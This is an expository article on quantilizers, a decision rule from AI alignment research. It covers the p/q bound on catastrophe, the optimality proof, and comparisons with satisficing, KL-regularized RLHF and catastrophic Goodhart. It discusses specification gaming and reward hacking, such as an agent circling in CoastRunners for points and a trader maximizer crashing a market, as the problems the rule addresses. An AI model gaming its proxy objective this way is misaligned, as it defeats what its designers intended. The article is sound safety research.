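# Quantilizers: bounding the probability of catastrophe relative to a base distribution

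## What a quantilizer is and the problem it was proposed for

A quantilizer is a decision rule that starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random among the best few per cent. A maximizer, by contrast, always takes the highest-scoring action. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, study quantilizers because the rule limits how much more likely a disaster is than under the original distribution. Sampling from the top tenth makes a disaster at most ten times as likely.

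Jessica Taylor proposed the rule while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. *Quantilization*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, dates her first post about it to 28 September 2015. A paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, followed in 2016 for the AI, Ethics and Society workshop at AAAI-16, a large AI conference. Ryan Carey, who later tested the rule on simple games, calls it the first formal proposal against specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while failing at what the designer wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch reached the same rule independently in 2017 while working on planning inside a learned model of the world. The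 LessWrong page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Why a maximizer goes wrong

Taylor's own example is a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the workshop paper, reproduces this example from the abstract. The designers wrote a utility function that counts profit but not market stability, perhaps because no trader they knew could have threatened that stability. A system that searches a much wider range of plans than those traders may find some that earn a great deal by crashing the market, and its utility function doesn't penalize them.

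A score of this kind is a proxy utility, written U. It stands in for what people care about and may miss part of it. A system doesn't have to be powerful to game a proxy. Carey describes a program that learned to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling in one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. In other experiments, simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved long legs and fell over, which counted as moving fast.

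The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The best-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it, and adds that attempts to formalize it mathematically are recent.

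That name covers several different failures. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of someone who drafts a basketball team on height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest players will on average be less skilled than their height suggests, which is disappointing but seldom disastrous. A worse failure, which they call extremal Goodhart, occurs when the search reaches a region where the link between score and aim no longer holds at all, as with the trader whose most profitable plans break the market. They find this form especially worrying because mild optimization may give no sign of it. A trading program that searches only ordinary plans can look fine for years, and a stronger search over the same score can then select a very different kind of plan.

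A score that is accurate on average can still mislead a maximizer. Suppose that U overrates actions by 10 points on average when a person picks them in the usual way. U could still be exactly right about every action except one, which the person takes one time in a hundred and which U overrates by 1,000 points. A maximizer will choose that action every time if the error puts it at the top of the ranking.

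*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether hard optimization of a proxy does harm depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, where it damages the goal. Problems are more likely when the tail is long. A designer who knew that large errors were vanishingly rare would therefore have less reason to limit a maximizer. Taylor's proposal is for designers who don't know this but do know a way of choosing actions that has been tolerably safe so far.

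### The rule

An *action* is whatever the agent chooses in one draw, which may be a single move or a whole plan. In tasks with many steps, Carey treats an entire policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) as one action. The *base distribution*, D, gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a human in the same position would take it. The *proxy utility*, U, gives each action a score. Because an action's consequences are usually uncertain, this score is an expected value, and computing it requires a model of what the action would lead to. A *catastrophe* is any outcome that the designer specifies in advance as one to avoid, such as a market crash. The fraction of D that the agent samples from is *q*, a number above 0 and at most 1.

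Given these, a q-quantilizer works as follows.

1. Rank the actions by U, from best to worst.
2. Go down the ranking and add up the probabilities that D gives to the actions, until the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point.
3. Divide the probabilities of what remains by q, so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Draw one action at random with these new probabilities, and take it.

The fraction in step 2 is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of actions, so "the top 10%" may be a single common action or thousands of rare ones.

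The cut will often fall in the middle of an action, or of several actions with the same score, and the exact definition has to cover this. For an action a, let *above(a)* be the total probability under D of all actions that score higher than a. Let *level(a)* be the total probability under D of all actions that score exactly the same as a, with a itself included. The quantilizer then takes a with probability Q(a), where

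- Q(a) = D(a)/q, if above(a) + level(a) ≤ q;
- Q(a) = 0, if above(a) ≥ q;
- Q(a) = (D(a)/q) × (q − above(a))/level(a), otherwise.

The last line covers the actions at the cut. The actions above the cut use up part of q, and those at the cut share the rest in proportion to their probabilities under D. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also uses this convention. Carey instead orders tied actions arbitrarily, which changes how often the agent takes each one but not the agent's expected score. Under either convention, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, and the safety guarantee depends on that inequality.

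U makes the agent useful because it favours plans that a person would rarely think of or carry out well. D supplies what the designer forgot to put into U. People who would never crash a market may not think to write "do not crash the market" into a specification, but their behaviour still follows that rule. Carey requires that any behaviour the designer wants but does not encode in the utility function appear in the demonstrations. In an example from MIRI's summary, a system tasked with reducing cancer rates could do so by spreading some other deadly disease. If D gives that plan almost no probability, the quantilizer will rarely choose it, however highly it scores under U.

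Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if the picker cannot vouch for any particular apple. Someone who looks for the apple that scores highest on a faulty standard may end up choosing only from the bad ones.

### A worked example

In this version of the trader example, the trader has six possible plans for the day, and the numbers are invented. The base distribution D is how often the firm's human traders would choose each plan, and U is the expected profit in thousands of dollars. The only catastrophe is a market crash, which only plan 1 causes. The human traders would choose plan 1 one day in a hundred, which is far too often for a real trading floor but keeps the arithmetic simple.

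| Plan | D | U | Q for q = 0.2 | Q for q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bet on a fall, then sell until the market crashes | 0.01 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2. Buy one company's shares after long research | 0.09 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 3. Buy shares across a promising industry | 0.30 | 40 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4. Trade on small price gaps between exchanges | 0.10 | 40 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5. Hold an index fund | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
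| 6. Buy on a rumour | 0.10 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

For q = 0.2, plans 1 and 2 are included in full and contribute 0.10 of the required 0.2 probability. Plans 3 and 4 tie at a score of 40 and have a combined probability of 0.40 under D, but only 0.10 more is needed. We split that 0.10 three to one, in proportion to their probabilities under D, so plan 3 contributes 0.075 and plan 4 contributes 0.025. Dividing each plan's contribution by 0.2 gives the column in the table.

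For q = 0.05, the quantilizer keeps all 0.01 of plan 1's base probability and 0.04 of plan 2's 0.09. Dividing these amounts by 0.05 gives plan 1 a probability of 0.20 and plan 2 a probability of 0.80.

The expected profit rises from 32.4 under D to 92 for q = 0.2 and 228 for q = 0.05. Much of this increase is worthless to the firm, because Plan 1 alone accounts for 45 of the 92 and 180 of the 228. On days without a crash, the average profit is about 24 under D, 49 for q = 0.2 and 60 for q = 0.05. Moving from D to q = 0.2 therefore doubles the average profit on those days but makes a crash five times as likely. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 adds only about a fifth to that average, while the probability of a crash quadruples. Someone who looked only at U would see that smaller values of q do better and would miss the growing risk of a crash.

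### From imitation to optimization

With q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces D, so the trading program behaves like the firm's own staff and crashes the market one day in a hundred. As q shrinks, the program concentrates on fewer, higher-scoring plans, and in the limit it always takes the best action to which D gives any probability. In the example, it reaches this limit at q = 0.01, where plan 1 fills the whole top fraction and the market crashes every day. Quantilizing gives no protection when q is as small as the probability of catastrophe under D.

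Even at that end the agent differs from an unrestricted maximizer. A seventh plan might be for the program to break into the exchange's computers and credit itself with a billion dollars. No trader at the firm would or could do this, so D gives it probability zero. A maximizer that knew of the plan would choose it, but a quantilizer would not for any value of q, because the plan's probability under D divided by q is still zero.

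MIRI's summary describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant interpret quantilization as a formal version of the instruction to "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much".

### How it differs from satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in 1956 for looking through the alternatives until one is good enough, then stopping. MIRI presents quantilization as a formalization of this idea. The motive is the same, since an agent that settles for a good plan has less reason to look for an extraordinary one.

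But a threshold alone permits every action that meets it. A trader who is satisfied with a profit of 40 may take any of plans 1 to 4, including the one that crashes the market, which is the most profitable. Whether the market survives depends on which plan the search finds first, and the definition of satisficing doesn't specify that. MIRI's summary also objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer and hand the job over to it. A quantilizer may avoid this problem if such a move is rare under D.

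The two rules coincide if the satisficer draws its candidates at random from D and keeps the first that passes. With a threshold of 40, this procedure is a 0.5-quantilizer, because plans 1 to 4 hold half of D's probability. With a threshold of 100, it is a 0.01-quantilizer, because only plan 1 can pass, and it crashes the market every time. So a designer who sets a threshold also sets a value of q, often without knowing which, and an ambitious threshold can make that value tiny. With a quantilizer, the designer instead sets q, and D and U determine the threshold, which is 40 for q = 0.2 and 60 for q = 0.05.

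## From the base probability of catastrophe to the quantilizer's

In the trader example, the quantilizer's chance of a crash was 5% for q = 0.2 and 20% for q = 0.05. Both figures equal p/q, where p = 0.01 is the base probability of catastrophe, and no other set of scores could have made them higher. In general, a q-quantilizer causes a catastrophe with probability at most p/q, whatever the base distribution and proxy utility.

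### The proof

The proof uses the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so the quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Above and below the cut, the inequality follows from the definition. At the cut, where several actions may be tied, the rule multiplies D(a)/q by (q − above(a))/level(a). The cut falls inside the tied group, so the group's total probability, level(a), is greater than the q − above(a) still needed to reach q. The fraction is therefore less than 1, and each action in the group gets less than D(a)/q. Carey proves the same inequality for the version that orders ties arbitrarily, where a single action at the cut gets the remaining probability.

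Now let c(a) be the probability that action a leads to a catastrophe. It is 1 for selling until the market crashes, 0 for a harmless plan, and somewhere in between for most real plans. The base catastrophe probability is the average of c under D, so p = Σ D(a) × c(a), with the sum running over all actions. For the quantilizer:

1. P(catastrophe) = Σ Q(a) × c(a)
2. ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a)
3. = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)
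4. = p/q

Line 1 multiplies the chance of taking each action by the chance that it ends in catastrophe and adds up the results. Line 2 replaces every Q(a) with D(a)/q, which is at least as large. This step needs c(a) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Line 3 moves the constant 1/q outside the sum, and the remaining sum is p.

The proof uses the same c(a) in line 1 and in the definition of p. This rests on the empirical assumption that an order to sell a million shares is as dangerous when the program places it as when a human trader does. If other traders react differently because they know a program is selling, c(a) changes and the proof no longer applies.

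A designer rarely knows p exactly, but an upper limit is enough. If an action drawn from D has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing catastrophe, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 100 chance.

### What the designer doesn't need to know

The proxy utility U appears in none of the four lines. It determines which actions end up in the top fraction, but the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q holds for any ranking. Even if a saboteur wrote U to rank the most destructive plans first, the probability of catastrophe would still be at most p/q. The saboteur could raise that bound only by changing D or q.

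Nobody has to identify the dangerous actions either. The proof uses c(a), but the designer only needs to know its average under D. For example, a firm might know that its traders disrupt the market about one day in 10,000 without knowing which trades are responsible or how. A filter, by contrast, has to recognize a dangerous plan in order to block it.

The inequality also covers every kind of bad outcome at once. With q = 0.1, a market crash is at most ten times as likely as under D, and the same bound applies to insider trading and to any failure that nobody at the firm has thought of. The designer has to define a catastrophe to estimate p, but the factor of ten doesn't depend on the definition.

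Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a similar guarantee for a different method. They address outputs whose danger no inspection can reveal, such as an ordinary-looking image that carries a secret message or a long program with a planted security hole. Their algorithm works in rounds and combines k generative models. They assume that s of the models are safe, without knowing which ones.

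1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start another round, and give no answer at all after R failed rounds.

An output that only one model would produce is therefore unlikely to be accepted. In any one round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that. Summed over all unsafe outputs, the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of "unsafe".

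The number of rounds R in consensus sampling has the same role as 1/q in a quantilizer. The designer of a quantilizer accepts the extra risk to get higher scores, while the user of consensus sampling accepts it to get fewer refusals to answer.

### Why a maximizer has no such bound

Suppose the firm's traders would take the highest-scoring action one day in a million, and that this action always causes a crash and no other action does. Then p is one in a million, but a maximizer takes the action every time, a million times as often as the traders, and always crashes the market. Hiring more careful traders could lower p to one in a billion, but it wouldn't change what the maximizer does, because the maximizer doesn't use D.

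The comparison is worse for actions that have zero probability under D, such as the plan to break into the exchange's computers. Carey uses such an action to prove that a rule that sometimes chooses actions outside D has no guaranteed limit on its average harm. The action's harm can be set to any size. The average harm under D stays at zero, because the action has zero probability there, but the average harm under the rule grows with the harm assigned to the action.

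A long record of safe behaviour by human traders is no evidence that the plan a maximizer chooses is safe, if those traders would never have tried it. The plan may still happen to be harmless.

### The general form: any non-negative cost

Taylor's result is broader than a bound on catastrophes. Let c be any cost function, meaning an unknown harm of zero or more attached to each action. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the expected cost under D:

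E[c(a)] under Q ≤ (1/q) × E[c(a)] under D.

The proof is the same four lines, with "expected cost" in place of "probability of catastrophe". The bound on catastrophes is the special case in which c(a) is a probability and so never exceeds 1.

A useful choice of c is the amount by which U overrates an action. The score in the first section was too high by 10 points on average, so a 0.1-quantilizer's average error is at most 100 points. It is exactly 100 if the one overrated action is at the top of the ranking, because the quantilizer then makes the 1,000-point error one time in ten. So if the quantilizer's expected score is 150 and U never underrates an action, a designer can count on an expected true value of at least 50.

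The converse is also true. If a rule takes some action 50 times as often as D does, and that action is the only costly one, the rule's expected cost is 50 times that of D. So a rule can stay within Taylor's limit for every cost function only if it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as D. Among the rules that meet this condition, the quantilizer has the highest expected U.

The bound on expected cost requires costs to be non-negative, so it can fail when U misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the actions under D bring a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden cost under D is zero, so the bound for a 0.5-quantilizer would be zero divided by 0.5, which is also zero. But if the harmful half scores higher on U, the quantilizer chooses only harmful actions, and its average hidden cost is 100.

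Carey extends the theorem to cover this. If no action's hidden benefit exceeds b, and the average hidden loss under D is at most k, then the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

(k + (1 − q) × b)/q.

With k = 0, b = 100 and q = 0.5, this comes to 100, which equals the loss in the example. The formula helps explain why, as MIRI mentions in its summary, quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large benefits can cancel large harms in the average for D, and the quantilizer may keep the harms while losing the benefits. The bound on the probability of catastrophe doesn't have this problem, because a probability is never negative.

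### When the risk reaches the bound

The p/q bound is a worst case, and the actual risk can be far lower. An exact formula shows by how much. A q-quantilizer behaves like someone who draws from D repeatedly and keeps the first action that falls in the top fraction. (An action at the cut counts as part of the top fraction with probability (q − above(a))/level(a), so that the top fraction holds exactly q.) The quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is therefore the probability of catastrophe under D given that the action is in the top fraction. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the probability under D of both things happening, divided by q. For any p above zero, we can rewrite it as

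P(catastrophe) = P(top fraction | catastrophe) × p/q.

The conditional probability on the right, taken under D, is the share of D's catastrophes that come from actions in the top fraction. This share can't exceed 1, so the formula gives the p/q bound again, and the risk equals p/q only when all of D's catastrophes come from the top fraction.

If p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, then p/q = 0.01. In a million draws from D, about 10,000 fall in the top 1% and about 100 lead to catastrophe. The quantilizer's risk depends on how many of those 100 are among the 10,000.

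| Where the danger lies | Catastrophes among the 10,000 top draws | P(top fraction given catastrophe) | Quantilizer's probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to U | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| All in the top fraction | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All below the top fraction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an action's score is unrelated to whether it is catastrophic, the top hundredth contains a hundredth of the catastrophes, and the quantilizer is exactly as safe as D. If all the catastrophic actions score in the top hundredth, the quantilizer is a hundred times as likely as D to cause a catastrophe. If they all score below it, the quantilizer never takes them. Other cases fall between these extremes. For example, if 30 of the 100 catastrophes are in the top hundredth, the risk is 0.003.

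A single agent can be in different rows of this table for different catastrophes. Plans that would bankrupt the trading firm mostly lose money, so they score low on profit, and the quantilizer may well be less likely than the firm's staff to ruin it. But plans that crash the market at other people's expense can be very profitable. In the trader example, the crash plan was the most profitable of all, so the risk was exactly p/q.

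A designer would be unwise to plan for a risk much lower than p/q when U fails to penalize the catastrophe. People worry about maximizers because harmful shortcuts often score well, and if they do, dangerous actions are concentrated near the top of the ranking. A designer who wants to claim a lower risk needs evidence about how past disasters scored, but with p = 0.0001, even a record of 10,000 decisions would contain only about one disaster.

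If p is at least as large as q, the bound p/q is at least 1 and gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. With p = 0.0001, the bound is 50% at q = 0.0002 and reaches 100% at q = 0.0001. A catastrophe could then be certain, but it could also be less likely, since the dangerous actions may all score badly.

Kalai and colleagues say their guarantee is likewise meaningful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. They consider a multiple of that risk tolerable for the particular danger of an AI system pursuing its own goals, because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to do so. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold increase for a quantilizer is acceptable if p is one in a billion but probably not if p is one in a thousand.

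### Probability of catastrophe and expected harm

The p/q bound limits the probability of a catastrophe but not its severity. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the probability of a crash under the quantilizer is at most 1%, whether the crash costs the public $10 billion or $10 trillion. For a $10 billion crash, the expected cost per draw is $1 million under D and at most $100 million under the quantilizer. For a $10 trillion crash, it is $1 billion under D and at most $100 billion under the quantilizer.

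Bounding the expected harm therefore requires the general form of the theorem and a limit on the average harm under D. A small p doesn't guarantee that limit. Suppose there is no largest possible crash, and a crash ten times as harmful is always ten times rarer. Each tenfold step in harm then adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite even if the total probability of a crash is tiny. The theorem then puts no limit on the quantilizer's expected harm.

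A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers out of language models, raises a version of this problem, saying that the guarantee fails without a cap on the hidden cost of each action. That is slightly too strict, because the proof needs only a finite average cost under D, which is possible without a cap. A cap is still the simplest way to get a usable number. If no catastrophe has a cost above H, the expected harm from catastrophes is at most H × p/q. Someone replying on the same page doubts that useful caps exist, and it is hard to see how to set one for something like a global financial crisis.

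Without any cap, the designer can still limit the chance of harm above a chosen size. The outcomes that cause more than $1 trillion in damage form a set, so the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as D to produce one of them. The same holds for any other threshold, even if the average harm is infinite. When nobody can estimate how much harm a disaster would do, a bound on its probability may be the only bound available.

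### The premises

The proof concerns a single draw from the exact distribution Q, and a working system may depart from this. Carey points out that the quantilizers in his experiments had only a sample of demonstrations instead of D itself, and only approximated Q. If such errors make a sampler behave differently from a true quantilizer in 2% of draws, and all of those draws could be catastrophic, the limit rises from p/q to p/q + 0.02, which triples it when p/q = 0.01.

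Repeated draws also add risk, because each one is another chance of catastrophe. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly. The guarantee for consensus sampling also applies to one prompt at a time.

The p/q bound depends on four premises:

1. The designer knows p, or at least an upper limit on it.
2. The sampler really draws from D and keeps only the top fraction q.
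3. One draw covers the whole course of action.
4. Harm depends on the action and not on how the agent chose it.

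## Why sample from the top fraction rather than limit the agent another way

The p/q bound holds for every rule that takes no action more than 1/q times as often as D does, and the quantilizer is one of many such rules. The reason to prefer it is that it has the highest expected score of them all, by Taylor's optimality theorem.

### The optimality proof

The first half of the proof is the converse from the previous section. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as D does, the rule would violate Taylor's limit when only that action has a cost.

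So each action has an allowance of D(a)/q. The allowances add up to 1/q, but a rule has a total probability of only 1 to distribute. The quantilizer gets the highest expected U within these allowances by giving the action with the highest U its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out.

To check that no permitted rule S does better, let t be the score at the cut and compare Q with S:

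- Above the cut, U(a) > t and Q(a) is the full allowance, so Q(a) ≥ S(a).
- Below the cut, U(a) < t and Q(a) = 0, so Q(a) ≤ S(a).
- At the cut, U(a) = t.

In all three cases, (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − t) is at least zero, so its sum over all actions is also at least zero. Q and S each sum to 1, so the terms with t cancel, and the expected U under Q is at least the expected U under S.

The theorem also explains why the quantilizer picks at random. In the trader example with q = 0.2, each plan's allowance is five times its base probability. A rule that always takes the same plan gives it probability 1, so that plan's allowance must be at least 1. Only plan 3 (allowance 1.5) and plan 5 (allowance 2) meet this condition. The better of these earns 40, while the quantilizer's expected profit is 92. If D spreads its probability over thousands of rare plans, no plan has an allowance of at least 1,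 so every permitted rule has to randomize.

### An adversary who chooses the errors

Taylor also derives the quantilizer without referring to catastrophes. In this derivation, U is an estimate of an action's true value, and the designer knows only that its average error under D is at most k. An adversary sees the designer's rule and then chooses which actions U gets wrong. Underrating an action would only help the designer, so the adversary makes U overrate actions.

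The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole error on the action with the highest probability ratio. An action with base probability D(a) can carry an error of k/D(a), and the rule takes it with probability S(a), so the expected loss is k × S(a)/D(a). The true value that a rule S can guarantee is therefore

expected U under S − k × (highest probability ratio of S).

The guarantee is expected U minus a bound on expected cost. That bound is the same for all rules with the same maximum ratio of an action's probability to its base probability, so the best of these rules is the one with the highest expected U, which is a quantilizer. The designer still has to choose q. If no q gives a guarantee above zero, Taylor's agent does nothing.

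Suppose k = 10 in the trader example. The crash plan has a base probability of 0.01, so its score under U could be up to 10/0.01 = 1,000 too high. A maximizer picks this plan for its score of 900 and is therefore guaranteed only 900 − 1,000 = −100. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected score of 144, which could be up to 10/0.1 = 100 too high, so it is guaranteed an expected value of at least 44. Copying the firm's traders guarantees 22.4.

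Assuming that an adversary chooses the errors lets a designer plan without knowing how true values and errors are distributed. This may look too pessimistic, since real errors seldom come from an opponent. A designer who knew the distributions could work out which score has the highest expected true value and always take an action with that score, without randomizing. But the best score can depend heavily on how common extreme values are, and data about those is scarce.

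### Why the quantilizer keeps the very top

If the worst errors are at the top of the ranking, it seems sensible to cut off the top as well, for example by discarding the best 1% and sampling from the next 20%. In the trader example, this removes the crash plan and gives an expected profit of 49, all of it from days without a crash.

The amended rule works because we know which plan is dangerous. It still gives some actions five times their probability under D, so neither the p/q bound nor the guarantee against an adversary improves, while the expected score drops from 92 to 49. The probability taken from the crash plan also goes to other plans. If plan 3 were the dangerous one, the amended rule would choose it 41% of the time instead of 37.5%.

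Excluding the highest-scoring actions therefore helps only if the designer has reason to think that errors grow faster than scores among them. For example, a firm might reasonably distrust any plan with a projected profit higher than any honest trader has ever made. That judgment relies on knowledge of where U goes wrong, which the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require.

### Three limits compared

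Designers could also limit another common measure of how far a rule departs from D, such as the *chi-squared divergence* or the *KL divergence*. The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio over the rule's own choices, minus 1. The KL divergence is the average of that ratio's natural logarithm over the same choices. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 for every action it takes (apart from any at the cut), so its chi-squared divergence is 9 and its KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

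Any rule with a maximum ratio of 10 also has a chi-squared divergence of at most 9 and a KL divergence of at most ln 10, because an average can't exceed the maximum and an average logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The reverse doesn't hold, because the average can be low even when the ratio is enormous for a few actions.

Suppose p is one in a million, and we know only that a rule meets one of these limits. Let s be the rule's probability of catastrophe.

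With a maximum ratio of 10, s is at most 10p, or 0.001%.

For the chi-squared limit, let w(a) = S(a)/D(a) be the ratio, with c(a) as in the proof of the p/q bound. Multiplying out shows that s − p is the average of (w − 1) × (c − p) under D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, here at most 9. The average of (c − p)² is at most p(1 − p), because c lies between 0 and 1. So

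s ≤ p + √(9p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

For the KL limit, sort all outcomes into two groups, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Merging outcomes in this way can only lower the KL divergence, so

s × ln(s/p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln 10.

The left side equals ln 10 when s is about 0.203, so the rule could cause a catastrophe about one time in five.

| Limit | Value for a 0.1-quantilizer | Highest risk if p = one in a million | Highest risk if p = one in a billion |
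|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% | 0.0095% |
| KL divergence | ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 20% | 13% |

The last column shows how much a safer D helps under each limit. If D is a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the worst-case probability of catastrophe falls by a factor of a thousand under the first limit and about 32 under the second. Under the KL limit, it falls only from 20% to 13%.

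A limit on KL divergence is weak against rare catastrophes because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. A rule that causes a catastrophe 20% of the time takes the catastrophic actions about 200,000 times as often as D does. The logarithm of 200,000 is only 12.2, and a fifth of that is about 2.4, just over the limit. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, and a fifth of 200,000 is 40,000, far above the limit of 9.

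These are worst cases, which a rule reaches only if it uses its whole allowance on catastrophes. They still give some support to a complaint in *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking (another name for gaming the proxy). In a table of possible remedies, it lists quantilization separately from regularization, which keeps a policy close to a safe one, and objects that regularization uses a distance "unrelated to risk". KL divergence is only very loosely connected to risk, whereas the connection is exact for the maximum ratio. The table's objection to quantilization is that "good enough" is hard to assess.

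### A bonus for likely actions

A simpler idea is to keep the maximizer and add a bonus for actions that are likely under D. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) + λ × ln D(a), where λ sets the size of the bonus. Carey points out that such an agent still tends to settle on one action, and if that action does serious hidden harm, the agent does that harm every time.

In the trader example, the agent picks the crash plan for every λ below about 241. Above that, it always holds the index fund and earns 10, less than the 32.4 that the firm's traders average. The bonus for an action depends on how likely the action is under D, but it doesn't shrink as the agent takes that action more often, so nothing discourages the agent from taking it every time.

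### What KL-regularized training aims for

A KL penalty on the whole rule does discourage this. It is the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements, and its output serves as U. They then train the language model to score well without moving too far from a reference model, which serves as D. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, report that most existing approaches use the KL divergence for this. The objective is

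expected U under S − β × KL(S, D),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best rule reweights D exponentially:

S*(a) = D(a) × exp(U(a)/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under D. To see why, substitute S* into the objective, which becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(S, S*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so S = S* is the best choice.

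If U has a limited range, this rule avoids the worst case in the table. Its probability ratio is exp(U(a)/β)/Z, which can't exceed exp(range/β), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. Its risk is therefore at most p × exp(range/β). A KL penalty with a bounded score thus limits the ratio, but the limit loosens quickly as β shrinks. It is about 10 when β is 43% of the range, as for a 0.1-quantilizer, and about 22,000 when β is 10% of the range.

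By Taylor's theorem, the exponential rule can't do better than a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio, and the trader example shows how much worse it can do. The exponential rule with β = 400 and the matching quantilizer (q ≈ 0.12) both crash the market on 8.3% of days, 8.3 times as often as the firm's traders. On days without a crash, the quantilizer earns 56 on average, compared with 25 for the exponential rule and 24 for the traders. The crash plan scores so much higher than the others that a β large enough to keep the crash plan's probability low leaves the ordinary plans with almost the same relative probabilities as in D.

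### Heavy-tailed errors

If U has no upper limit, the exponential rule may have no ratio limit either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case, writing the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. It proves that if the score is *heavy-tailed* under D, meaning that very large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function, then some rule has an arbitrarily high expected score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

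The construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some fixed c. Each of those outcomes scores at least t, so the expected score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

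For example, suppose that under D the probability of a score above t is 1/t², for any t above 1. A score above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the expected score and produces a KL divergence of only 0.0017. In the other 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the agent behaves as D does, so if V is light-tailed, its expected value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. A quantilizer would need a q of one in 100 million to do the same, because the change makes scores above one million 100 million times as likely.

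But heavy tails can also make a quantilizer useless. In another theorem, Kwa and colleagues consider a satisficer that draws at random from the actions with a score of at least t, which makes it a quantilizer. If the error is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, the expected true utility falls back to D's average as t rises. Almost every action that meets a very high threshold does so because of a huge error, so a high score is little evidence of a high V. A moderate threshold can then beat an extreme one, so in this case excluding the highest-scoring actions would help.

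The opposite happens when the errors are independent of V and have sufficiently light tails. If V has no upper limit, its expected value then grows without limit as t rises. Independence is a strong condition, though, and light tails are not enough without it. In a counterexample from the same paper, V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre actions (V between −1 and 1), and is exactly zero for all others. Its tails are light, but very high scores come mostly from mediocre actions with lucky errors, so the expected V tends to zero as t rises.

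Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applied in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 for a gain of about 0.02 in reward.

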